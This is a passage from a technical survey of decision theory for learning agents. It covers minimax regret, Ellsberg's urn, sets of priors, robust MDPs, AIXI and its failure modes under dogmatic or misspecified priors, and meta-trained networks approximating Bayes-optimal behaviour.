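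The theorem does little to narrow the choice of prior, since even "always choose a" is optimal for someone certain of E1. It also applies to only one decision problem at a time. Suppose the agent that minimises worst-case regret gets an extra action that returns 14 in E1 and −10 in E2. The best return in E1 is now 14, so the worst regrets are 4 for a, 10 for b, 6 for c and 14 for the new action. The agent switches from c to a, even though it doesn't choose the new action. A Bayesian whose prior favours c would not make this switch, because adding an option doesn't change the average returns of the old ones.

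### The least favourable prior

A worst-case regret guarantee is also a guarantee about priors. For a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed horizon, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that

min over π of max over μ of R(π, μ) = max over ξ of min over π of Σ ξ(μ) R(π, μ)

where R(π, μ) is the regret of policy π in environment μ. On the left, the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the worst environment. On the right, the opponent commits to a prior, and the agent responds with the Bayes-optimal policy.

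The proof treats the problem as a game between an agent who chooses a policy and an opponent who chooses the environment. An opponent who already knows the policy gains nothing by randomising over environments, because an average of regrets is never larger than the largest one. The average regret is linear in the prior and in the probabilities with which the agent mixes deterministic policies, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the average regret under optimal play is the same whichever player moves first.

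In the table, the average regrets are 4(1 − p) for a, 6p for b and 2 for c. The smallest of these is 2 when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and less than 2 for every other p. The priors in that range are the least favourable, and their regret of 2 equals the smallest worst-case regret. For any prior, the lowest achievable average regret is a lower limit on every algorithm's worst-case regret. Theorists can use this link to prove that a task is hard.

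A Bayes-optimal policy for a least favourable prior can still do badly in the worst case. At p = 1/2, a and c both have an average regret of 2, but a's regret can reach 4. The agent may also have to randomise to minimise its worst-case regret. If c were not available, the agent would achieve the smallest worst-case regret, 2.4, by choosing a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also searched for these priors numerically. For a two-armed bandit with γ = 0.9, the least favourable prior they found was close to a Beta distribution for each arm with both starting counts equal to 0.8, which puts slightly more weight on extreme payout rates than a uniform prior. In tests with 16 candidate MDPs, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. This shows that choosing a uniform prior does not guard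 against the worst case, although the test favoured the minimax policy by measuring what that policy is designed to minimise. They leave open whether the equality holds for infinite families such as Dirichlet priors.

### Ellsberg's urn

Some cautious choices don't fit any prior. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people deliberately violate Savage's postulates. In the best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a person chooses between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

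| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, because they know red has a probability of 1/3. They also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, because they know "black or yellow" has a probability of 2/3. If these people were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean P(red) > P(black). The second would mean P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red). No prior satisfies both, whatever the utility of $100. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow.

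Not everyone avoids the unknown odds so strongly. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, ran a version with ten red balls and twenty others, and found that this aversion had only a secondary influence on people's choices. But Ellsberg's argument was also about what is reasonable, and that part doesn't depend on how many people avoid unknown odds.

### Sets of priors

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proposed a theory that allows Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set of priors, calculates each option's expected utility under every prior, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For the urn, the set could contain every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black any probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chances of winning are then 1/3 for bet 1, 0 for bet 2, 1/3 for bet 3 and 2/3 for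 bet 4, so the agent picks bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3.

The theory uses acts that assign a lottery to each state, as in Anscombe and Aumann's version of Savage's theorem. It replaces independence with two weaker axioms. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two acts with a third preserve the agent's preference between them only if the third act is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

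The urn shows why mixing can help. Betting on black and betting on yellow each have a lowest winning chance of 0, but tossing a fair coin to decide between them gives a winning chance of 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Full independence would require the coin toss to be no better than either bet, but certainty-independence doesn't, because it covers only mixtures with a constant bet and neither of these bets is constant.

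Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences follow the maxmin rule, for some utility and some closed, convex set of priors, if and only if they satisfy these two axioms along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, which means that the agent prefers an act that is better in every state. The set of priors is unique if the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another.

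The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. In the table of three actions, if the set contains only the prior of 0.8, the agent chooses a, as it would under ordinary expected utility. If the probability of E1 can be anything from 0 to 1, the agent chooses b, as it would under the worst-case rule. If the probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, the lowest averages are 4 for a, 4 for b and 4.4 for c, so the agent chooses c.

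This caution can stop an agent from learning. Suppose one arm of a slot machine is known to pay 0.6, and the set of priors includes one under which the other arm never pays. An agent that follows the maxmin rule never tries the other arm. Sunehag and Hutter weaken the axioms in a similar way but let the agent assume the most favourable environment instead. Given a choice between an option worth 0.7 to 0.8 and one worth 0.2 to 0.85, their optimistic agent investigates the second. An expected utility maximiser with uniform beliefs over these ranges and only one choice to make would take the first, which averages 0.75, over the second, which averages 0.525. The optimistic choice makes sense only if the agent can use what it learns in later choices.

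### Robust MDPs and infra-Bayesianism

A robust MDP extends the idea to sequences of actions. Each state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one list, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set at every step:

V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in the set for (s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

In the slippery corridor from the first section, each move failed with probability 0.2, and the cell next to the goal had a value of 0.976. If an agent guarding against the worst case knows only that the failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, it plans for 0.5. The cell's value then satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.909.

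Engineers often use robust MDPs when they train an agent in a simulation and deploy it in the real world. They assume the simulation is accurate to within some distance, and the sets contain everything within that distance. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) instead studies an agent that has to learn which sets are correct while it acts. The paper is part of infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that replaces single probability distributions with sets of them throughout the theory of learning agents.

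In their setting, the agent has a list of models, each of which assigns to every action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. A model is true if the environment's distribution always lies within the set for the action taken, but that distribution may change each time and depend on what the agent has done. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects well but can only set limits on what people will do. No model has to describe the world completely, and several can be true at once.

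The agent's regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best average that any true model guarantees. Suppose a true model guarantees that the left arm of a slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average, but places no limits on what the right arm pays. An agent with low regret will eventually average about 0.7 or more. If the list also contains a true model that guarantees 0.8 from the right arm, the agent will eventually average about 0.8 or more. An agent with low regret therefore has to learn, unlike the one that never tried the other arm.

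Appel and Kosoy base their general prediction method on an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who reliably profits if the model is true and the market's predictions fall outside the model's sets. Another bettor profits if the predictions overestimate rewards. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning, so the errors stay limited. The agent then picks actions that either have low regret or help it tell the models apart.

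The paper proves that regret grows at most as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms, for robust MDPs with S states, A actions, T episodes of H steps and a limit on the expected reward in each episode. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With five states, two actions and ten steps, the new bound becomes smaller after about 160,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and using the same scale of reward. For a robust version of linear bandits, the paper reduces the dependence on the number of dimensions Z from Z² to Z. Its algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it leaves open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret for robust MDPs.

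*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies sets of probabilities to AIXI, the theoretical agent discussed in the next section.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that an agent can be cautious without any of these rules. Its utility can rise more slowly as wealth grows, as Bernoulli proposed, and its prior can give weight to bad environments. A worst-case rule ignores how probable those environments are. If E2 had a probability of one in a thousand, b would still have the best worst-case return, but it would average 4 while a averaged 9.99. Under such a rule, the choice depends entirely on which environments the designer lists. Using a set of priors makes this dependence less extreme, but the designer still has to decide which priors to include, and the axioms don't determine that either.

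The other objection is that agents with sets of priors can abandon their plans. Suppose an agent holds bet 4, which pays for black or yellow. After the draw, it will learn whether the ball is yellow and may then swap to bet 3, which pays for red or yellow. If the ball is not yellow, updating every prior in the set by Bayes's rule gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers red and swaps.

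If utility is proportional to money, the agent valued bet 4 at $66.67 and bet 3 at $33.33 before the draw. If it foresees the swap, it would pay $10 to avoid both the information and the offer. Free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected return, as an earlier section showed. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory covers a single choice and has no rule for updating, so it neither requires this behaviour nor rules it out.

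One remedy is to enlarge the set until the agent's plans are consistent, by combining every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of red among the balls that aren't yellow. Robust MDPs already have this structure because the worst case at each step is independent of the others, which is why they have a Bellman equation. But for the urn, the enlarged set includes the possibility that all 90 balls are red, which the agent knows is false. The agent then chooses bet 3 from the start, so it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices.

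Infra-Bayesian agents instead keep track of what their plan would have earned in the events that did not happen. After learning that the ball is not yellow, such an agent still counts the prize for yellow, so it compares the bets as it did before the draw and keeps bet 4. This violates the consequentialism condition from an earlier section, because the choice depends on an event that the agent knows did not occur. A Bayesian agent can ignore that event because the prize for yellow adds the same amount to the value of both bets.

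## What happens when the prior is bad or omits the true environment?

A Bayesian agent can never learn that it is in an environment to which its prior gives no weight. A designer could try to avoid this problem by including every environment that a computer program can generate. Marcus Hutter defined an agent of this kind, called AIXI, in 2000. It follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) J(π, μ)

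The sum is over all environments μ whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below. J(π, μ) is the expected return of π in μ, as in the first section. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the prior weight of μ. An environment that takes 20 bits to specify therefore gets 1,024 times as much weight as one that takes 30. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this prior, and it updates the weights by Bayes's rule as it acts.

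Writers on AIXI usually assume rewards between 0 and 1 and multiply returns by 1 − γ, so values also lie between 0 and 1. The values below follow this convention.

### What theorists have proved about AIXI

AIXI extends Ray Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences, which uses the same kind of prior. If a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions Solomonoff's method makes is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. That length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. But a short program can translate from one machine to another, so changing the machine changes the limit only by a constant.

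*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews the known results about AIXI. If the true environment is in its class, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. AIXI is also admissible, in the sense of the previous section. The Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in the long run if the class contains only ergodic MDPs, in which no mistake is permanent, and the agent looks further and further ahead. No deterministic policy becomes optimal in the long run across all computable environments.

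AIXI isn't computable. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that no algorithm can settle on AIXI's actions, even with unlimited time to revise its answers. For any chosen ε, though, some algorithm can eventually settle on a policy whose value is within ε of AIXI's. A practical approximation from 2011 uses a much smaller class of environments and plans only to the end of the current episode. Sunehag and Hutter note that its designers added random moves because such short plans undervalue exploration.

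### Too little exploration

AIXI is only guaranteed to learn the value of the actions it takes. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI never learns to act optimally in some computable environments.

This can happen in a simple case. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) considers environments where a better option becomes available only after some unknown date. Suppose, similarly, that a left button always gives a reward of 0.5, while a right button gives nothing at first but may switch permanently to a reward of 1 at some date. The prior gives some weight to every possible date and some to the switch never happening.

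With γ = 0.9, and before multiplying by 1 − γ, pressing the left button forever is worth 5. A right button that gives reward is worth at most 10, and each unrewarded press of it forgoes 0.5. Pressing right can therefore be worthwhile only if the agent assigns a probability of at least 1/11 to the right button ever giving reward. Each failed press rules out every start date up to then but leaves the weight on "never" unchanged, so that probability falls. After finitely many failures the agent stops pressing right for good, and if the button starts giving reward later, the agent never finds out.

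An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero in every candidate environment. A deterministic agent can't meet this standard even in the button example. If it tests the right button finitely often, it fails when the button starts giving reward after the last test. If it tests infinitely often and the button never gives reward, it loses 0.05 of value at each test. A randomising agent can do better by testing with a probability that slowly falls towards zero. AIXI also fails a weaker standard, which requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

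### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of universal machine can make AIXI's behaviour much worse. For any computable policy π, such as "always press left", they define an environment ν (nu) that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from π. They then construct a universal prior that in effect gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), which are close to 1 − ε and ε when ε is small.

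As long as the agent follows π, ν and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation changes their weights. Suppose the agent expects a value of V from continuing with π. If it departs from π, it expects 0 under ν and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, which averages to at most

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

If V is above ε, the agent therefore stays with π. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects only 0.02 from the left button will keep pressing it, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time. The agent would discover that ν is false only by leaving π, which it never does. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half right.

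This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so an agent can fail even when its prior includes the true environment. Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind this prior as unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can simulate the reference machine with only 7 extra bits. For the reference machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program mainly has to describe the policy π, and "always press left" has a short description. The requirement doesn't exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies, and it doesn't specify which reference machine to use.

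No designer would choose such a prior on purpose, but a prior that merely exaggerates the danger of unfamiliar actions can have the same effect, because the agent avoids the actions that would correct its beliefs. The argument doesn't depend on universal machines, and Leike and Hutter extend it to Bayesian reinforcement learning in general.

The result also affects Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of machine intelligence, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score by definition if the test uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to 0 while other policies score close to 1, and a policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Which agent counts as the endpoint of machine intelligence therefore depends on the machine,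 although Genewein and colleagues call that endpoint, universal AI, "theoretically well understood".

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal (called "admissible" in the previous section), meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments.

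No policy σ improves on π in this way, even if π is "always press left". To improve on π, σ must choose a different action after some history h. But there is an environment that produces the observations and rewards in h, then gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent takes π's next action and 0 at every step if it doesn't. A program can generate this environment, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. π does better than σ there, so σ does not improve on π.

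In the previous section, admissibility excluded one action because the list of environments was short. It excludes nothing when the class contains, for every possible choice, an environment with a special reward for that choice. AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore not evidence that it acts well.

### Sampling instead of averaging

Thompson sampling avoids some of these problems by acting on one environment drawn from the posterior instead of averaging over all of them. Leike and colleagues' agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that account for almost all of the discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps account for 99 per cent of it.

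A dogmatic prior can't keep this agent following π forever. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture rather than from ν, and some of these draws will lead the agent to depart from π. If ν is true, the agent never receives a reward again after departing, so if it does receive one, it knows that ν is false.

Leike and colleagues prove that if the class of environments is countable and the prior gives the true one a positive weight, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best available value shrinks to zero. The environments need not be MDPs, and the agent need not be able to undo its mistakes. However, the theorem gives no rate and doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks to zero on every run. In their counterexample, testing the hidden option takes two steps. An agent that has taken the first step because of a wrong draw also takes the second, though turning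 back would be better. With γ = 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the best available value, and this happens infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

A small gap also doesn't imply a good total reward, because an agent in a trap has no better option. Leike and colleagues prove that regret per step falls to zero if the environment is recoverable, the discount never rises or reaches zero, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. An environment is recoverable if an agent that acts as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy is hardly worse off, as t grows, than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Recoverability is very demanding with a fixed γ, because the agent never gets more time to repair its mistakes. If the horizon grows, recoverability holds in any finite partially observable MDP in which the agent can always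 get from one state to another.

### Optimism

Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI is asymptotically optimal if its prior gives positive probability to the true environment and is optimistic, meaning that from some point on AIXI always expects at least as much value as the best policy could achieve in that environment. The proof uses the fact that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value eventually becomes accurate. Since this estimate is at least as high as the best achievable value, the value AIXI actually gets is eventually close to the best.

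A single prior may not stay optimistic, so Sunehag and Hutter give the agent a finite set of priors and let it act on whichever currently gives the highest expected utility. Each prior must assign nonzero probability to the true environment, but only one at a time has to be optimistic. For example, a designer could use universal priors based on several programming languages. If one of them were dogmatic, the agent could still stop following π whenever another prior gave a higher expected utility.

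This agent violates the conditions of rationality from an earlier section, under which an agent accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the reverse. Sunehag and Hutter loosen them as follows:

1. The agent either accepts or rejects each contract, but not both.
2. If it rejects x, it accepts −x. It may accept both.
3. If it rejects two contracts, it rejects any sum of positive multiples of them.
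4. It rejects any contract that loses in every event.

An agent that meets these conditions accepts a contract if its expected reward is positive under at least one of a set of probability distributions. Suppose a dispatcher's probabilities for a strike range from 0.2 to 0.3. The dispatcher accepts a contract that pays 2.9 in a strike and −1.1 otherwise, because its expected reward is 0.1 when the probability of a strike is 0.3. The dispatcher also accepts a contract that pays −3 in a strike and 1 otherwise, because its expected reward is 0.2 when the probability is 0.2. Together, the two contracts lose 0.1 whether or not there is a strike.

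Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent doesn't accept several contracts at once, and that an agent often has to accept a contract to find out what it pays. This is a reasonable defence of exploration, where the information can make up for the loss. It is weaker when someone offers the agent both contracts on the same strike, one after the other.

In return, the agent gets guarantees that AIXI lacks. If the true environment is one of M deterministic candidates, the optimistic agent falls more than ε short of the best available value on at most

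(M − 1) × log(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

steps. With 10 candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 414 steps. The bound is useless for large classes, but many environments share parts, which Sunehag and Hutter call laws. For example, 20 unknown features that are each fixed at 0 or 1 give more than a million environments but only 40 laws. Each observation that contradicts the agent's predictions rules out at least one law, and the bound falls from about 48 million steps to 921.

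For a finite class of M environments that involve chance, the agent drops any candidate that gives the history less than z times the probability the best candidate gives it. The agent is then asymptotically optimal with probability at least 1 − z(M − 1), which is 0.991 for M = 10 and z = 0.001. The remaining risk is that an unlucky history leads it to drop the true environment.

### When every model is wrong

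All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true environment some weight. Without realizability, more data can make an agent more confident in a false model.

Suppose the earlier slot machine, which the agent believes pays on either 3/4 or 1/4 of plays, really pays on 60 per cent. Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of the "good" model by 3, and each loss divides them by 3. After 100 plays with 60 payouts, the odds are 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the agent can also use an old machine known to pay 70 per cent of the time, it will still choose the new one, because it expects that machine to pay 75 per cent of the time. On average, each play earns 0.1 less than the old machine would and strengthens the agent's belief in the "good" model.

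In general, when observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence measures how much worse the model predicts than the truth does, on average:

D = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Here p gives the true probabilities and q the model's. In the example, the divergence is 0.054 for the good model and 0.274 for the bad one. If the machine paid half the time, the divergences would be equal and the posterior would never converge. The odds would depend only on the number of payouts minus the number of losses, and the agent would swing between being nearly certain of one model and nearly certain of the other.

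Sunehag and Hutter use Hutter's 2009 result for observations that depend on each other. With probability 1, either a model's predictions become indistinguishable from the truth, or the probability it gives to the history becomes vanishingly small compared with the true probability. But Bayes's rule compares the models only with each other, so one of them can still end up with nearly all the weight.

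The model that predicts best isn't necessarily the best one to act on. A model that predicts camera images in detail but gets rare rewards wrong could have higher overall predictive accuracy than one that gets the rewards right but predicts the images poorly. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also affect what data it sees, so changing its policy can change which model fits best.

### Predictions that stop

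AIXI's own prior includes models with a different defect, which are programs that stop producing output. No algorithm can identify them all in advance. Their predicted probabilities therefore add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter ask how an agent should interpret the missing probability.

When a prior's probabilities sum to less than one, the missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the rewards are −1 and −2 instead, playing safe is worth −1 and taking the risk is worth −2/3. The agent then takes the risk, because the interaction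 may end before it receives any more negative rewards.

On the other reading, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, so the agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy with a Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expected utility across these distributions. If −2 is the worst possible reward, the risky action is worth −2, and the agent chooses the safe action. When all rewards are at least 0 and 0 is possible, the two readings give the same value, because the worst future gives zero reward, as death does. AIXI's usual value function is therefore a special case of the Choquet integral.

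Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI in this way from rewards to any continuous utility over histories, and prove that an optimal policy exists. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. The ignorance reading also doesn't require any model to be true, but it handles only missing predictions, not incorrect ones.

### Worlds that contain the agent

Even AIXI's enormous class of environments omits some that matter. AIXI isn't computable, so a world that contains another AIXI isn't computable either, and AIXI gives it zero prior probability. More generally, an agent that predicts another agent may need to model how that agent predicts it. Game theorists say a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the other agents' real policies a positive probability.

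A mathematical device called a reflective oracle solves this problem in theory. It answers questions about the output of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. If a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs each number half the time. Agents that use the oracle belong to the class of programs they reason about. Leike's thesis proves that agents using Thompson sampling over such a class learn to play nearly best responses to each other in any unknown computable multi-agent environment.

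*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because its learning problem is realizable and an algorithm can approximate the oracle in the limit. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which the paper considers a serious limitation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets the agent treat itself as part of the world. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including its own policy, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In the first section, the agent's actions cancelled out of Bayes's rule because its policy was the same under every hypothesis. Here the hypotheses can differ about the policy, so the actions don't cancel, and an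 agent's own choice can be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

In one example, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to its copy making the same choice as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. A standard agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, so it defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever the copy chooses.

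Philosophers still dispute whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence in this way. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior has a grain of truth, their agents' predictions converge to the truth and each agent eventually plays a near-best response to its own beliefs. They use reflective oracles to construct a prior that meets this condition and covers all computable universes.

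### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI and its earlier relatives all use models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that predicts only its own returns. For each action, a Bayesian mixture of predictors gives the probabilities of the possible returns over the next H steps. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted average return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. Because it must wait H steps to see each return, it rotates between separate predictors.

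Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, AIQI with suitable settings will, with probability 1, eventually stay within ε of the best available value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to act at random once in 1,000 steps, look 66 steps ahead, divide returns into 1,000 levels and rotate between 104 predictors. AIXI can't match this guarantee for small ε because it is deterministic. AIQI also comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value in the mixture environment, without assigning probabilities to environments. So for AIQI, the behavioural claim from the first section is nearly true in the long run, but the computational claim is false.

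The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that one of the predictors must give the correct probabilities of AIQI's returns under its own policy, which itself depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition too. Because AIQI never stops taking random actions, it will eventually fall into any trap that a random action can always trigger.

AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour, because it then estimates how good each action is if the other agent chooses all the later ones. AIXI can learn from such data if at least one policy can. Another agent, Self-AIXI, learns a model of its own policy along with one of the environment. The original proof that it learns to act optimally relied on unjustified assumptions, which Kim and Lee remove by adding random exploration.

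### Worlds that are bigger than the agent

Reflective oracles help an agent with unlimited computing power, but a real agent has limited computing power and is smaller than its world. With n bits of memory, it can be in at most 2ⁿ internal states, while the world contains those n bits and everything else. The agent might still know the world's laws, since a short program can generate a huge world, but it can't store the world's complete state or work out everything that will follow.

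The big world hypothesis is the idea that the world always exceeds the agent's capacity. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make it precise in *The World Is Bigger!* by placing the agent inside the environment, as part of the environment's computation. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of cells can be an agent, with some cells for its memory and others for its observations and actions. They prove that such an agent is equivalent to one interacting with a partially observable MDP that has infinitely many states. The world would still exceed the capacity of a larger agent, because any finite patch leaves an infinite grid outside it.

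An agent whose prior is bad or omits the true environment may do better to keep revising a rough model than to settle on a fixed one. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower an agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops. They found that deep nonlinear networks sustained interactivity poorly, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

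Under this objective, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This doesn't show that a reward-maximising agent must keep learning to be optimal, because interactivity by definition favours new things to learn. In a huge world with a simple task, such as always pressing the left button, a small fixed policy could still earn the highest possible return.

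## Do trained agents behave like Bayes-optimal expected utility maximisers?

Designers rarely program an agent to apply Bayes's rule or compare expected utilities. They train a neural network, which develops its way of learning and choosing during training. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why one kind of training should nevertheless push a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy.

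### Learning a prior from sampled tasks

Memory-based meta-learning trains a network with memory on many short episodes. At the start of each episode, the designer draws a task from a fixed distribution without identifying it to the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its average score across episodes. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new task only through what it stores in memory.

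A network could be trained to predict whether the slot machine from the first section will pay out on the next play. In each episode, the machine is equally likely to be good, paying out on 3/4 of plays, or bad, paying out on 1/4. Of 1,000 training episodes, about 500 will begin with a payout, about 375 of them from good machines and 125 from bad ones. The second play will pay out in about 375 × 0.75 + 125 × 0.25 = 312.5 of those 500 episodes, or 62.5 per cent. Designers usually score predictions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. After a first payout, the network gets the lowest average loss by predicting 0.625, which is also the Bayesian prediction. The designers don't need to apply Bayes's rule, because the episodes that begin with a payout already contain three times as many good machines as bad ones.

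The general argument is short. If tasks θ have probabilities P(θ) and the network gives a sequence τ the probability π(τ), the expected loss is

−Σ P(θ) Σ P(τ | θ) log π(τ) = −Σ P(τ) log π(τ)

where P(τ) is the sequence's probability in the mixture environment. The loss is smallest when π(τ) = P(τ) for every sequence. For a network that chooses actions, the designer replaces the loss with the return. The average return over sampled tasks is then an estimate of the Bayesian objective J(π, ξ), with the training distribution as the prior ξ, so the policy with the highest expected score is Bayes-optimal by definition.

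This argument identifies the best possible result of training. A real network may not reach it, for example because its memory is too small to distinguish histories that call for different actions. Ortega and colleagues assume realizability, so the argument doesn't apply to tasks missing from the training distribution. They also claim that the network's memory comes to track the statistics a Bayesian would need, such as the number of wins and losses on each arm.

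### Comparing networks with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on problems small enough to solve exactly. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting rolls of a die with unknown probabilities, and four two-armed bandit tasks, for which the Gittins index gives the optimal policy. Episodes lasted 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from one step to the next.

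The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent on both the prediction tasks and the bandits. The measure for the prediction tasks was the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the exact ones. The measure for the bandits was reward, because several policies can be optimal. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

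To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate the Bayes-optimal agent's state into the recurrent network's state, and another to do the reverse. They then checked whether a translated state led to the same predictions or actions as the original, and it mostly did. However, the states often matched about as closely before training as after it. Even an untrained recurrent network's state depends on its past inputs, so a translator may be able to recover the counts from it. The evidence that training created a Bayesian computation therefore comes mainly from the match in outputs, which untrained networks did not show.

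These networks were tiny, and each was trained on only one family of tasks. The later VariBAD agent, discussed in an earlier section, gave a similar result in a small grid.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models by training the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 on randomly drawn five-armed bandits, with 50 pulls each. Before every pull, the model read a summary of each arm's results, reasoned in text and named an arm. Some models learned by imitating worked calculations of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms with fewer pulls, and picks the arm with the highest total. Others learned by reinforcement, with one of three rewards: the payout itself, a score for how good the chosen arm really was, or a point for choosing the same arm as UCB.

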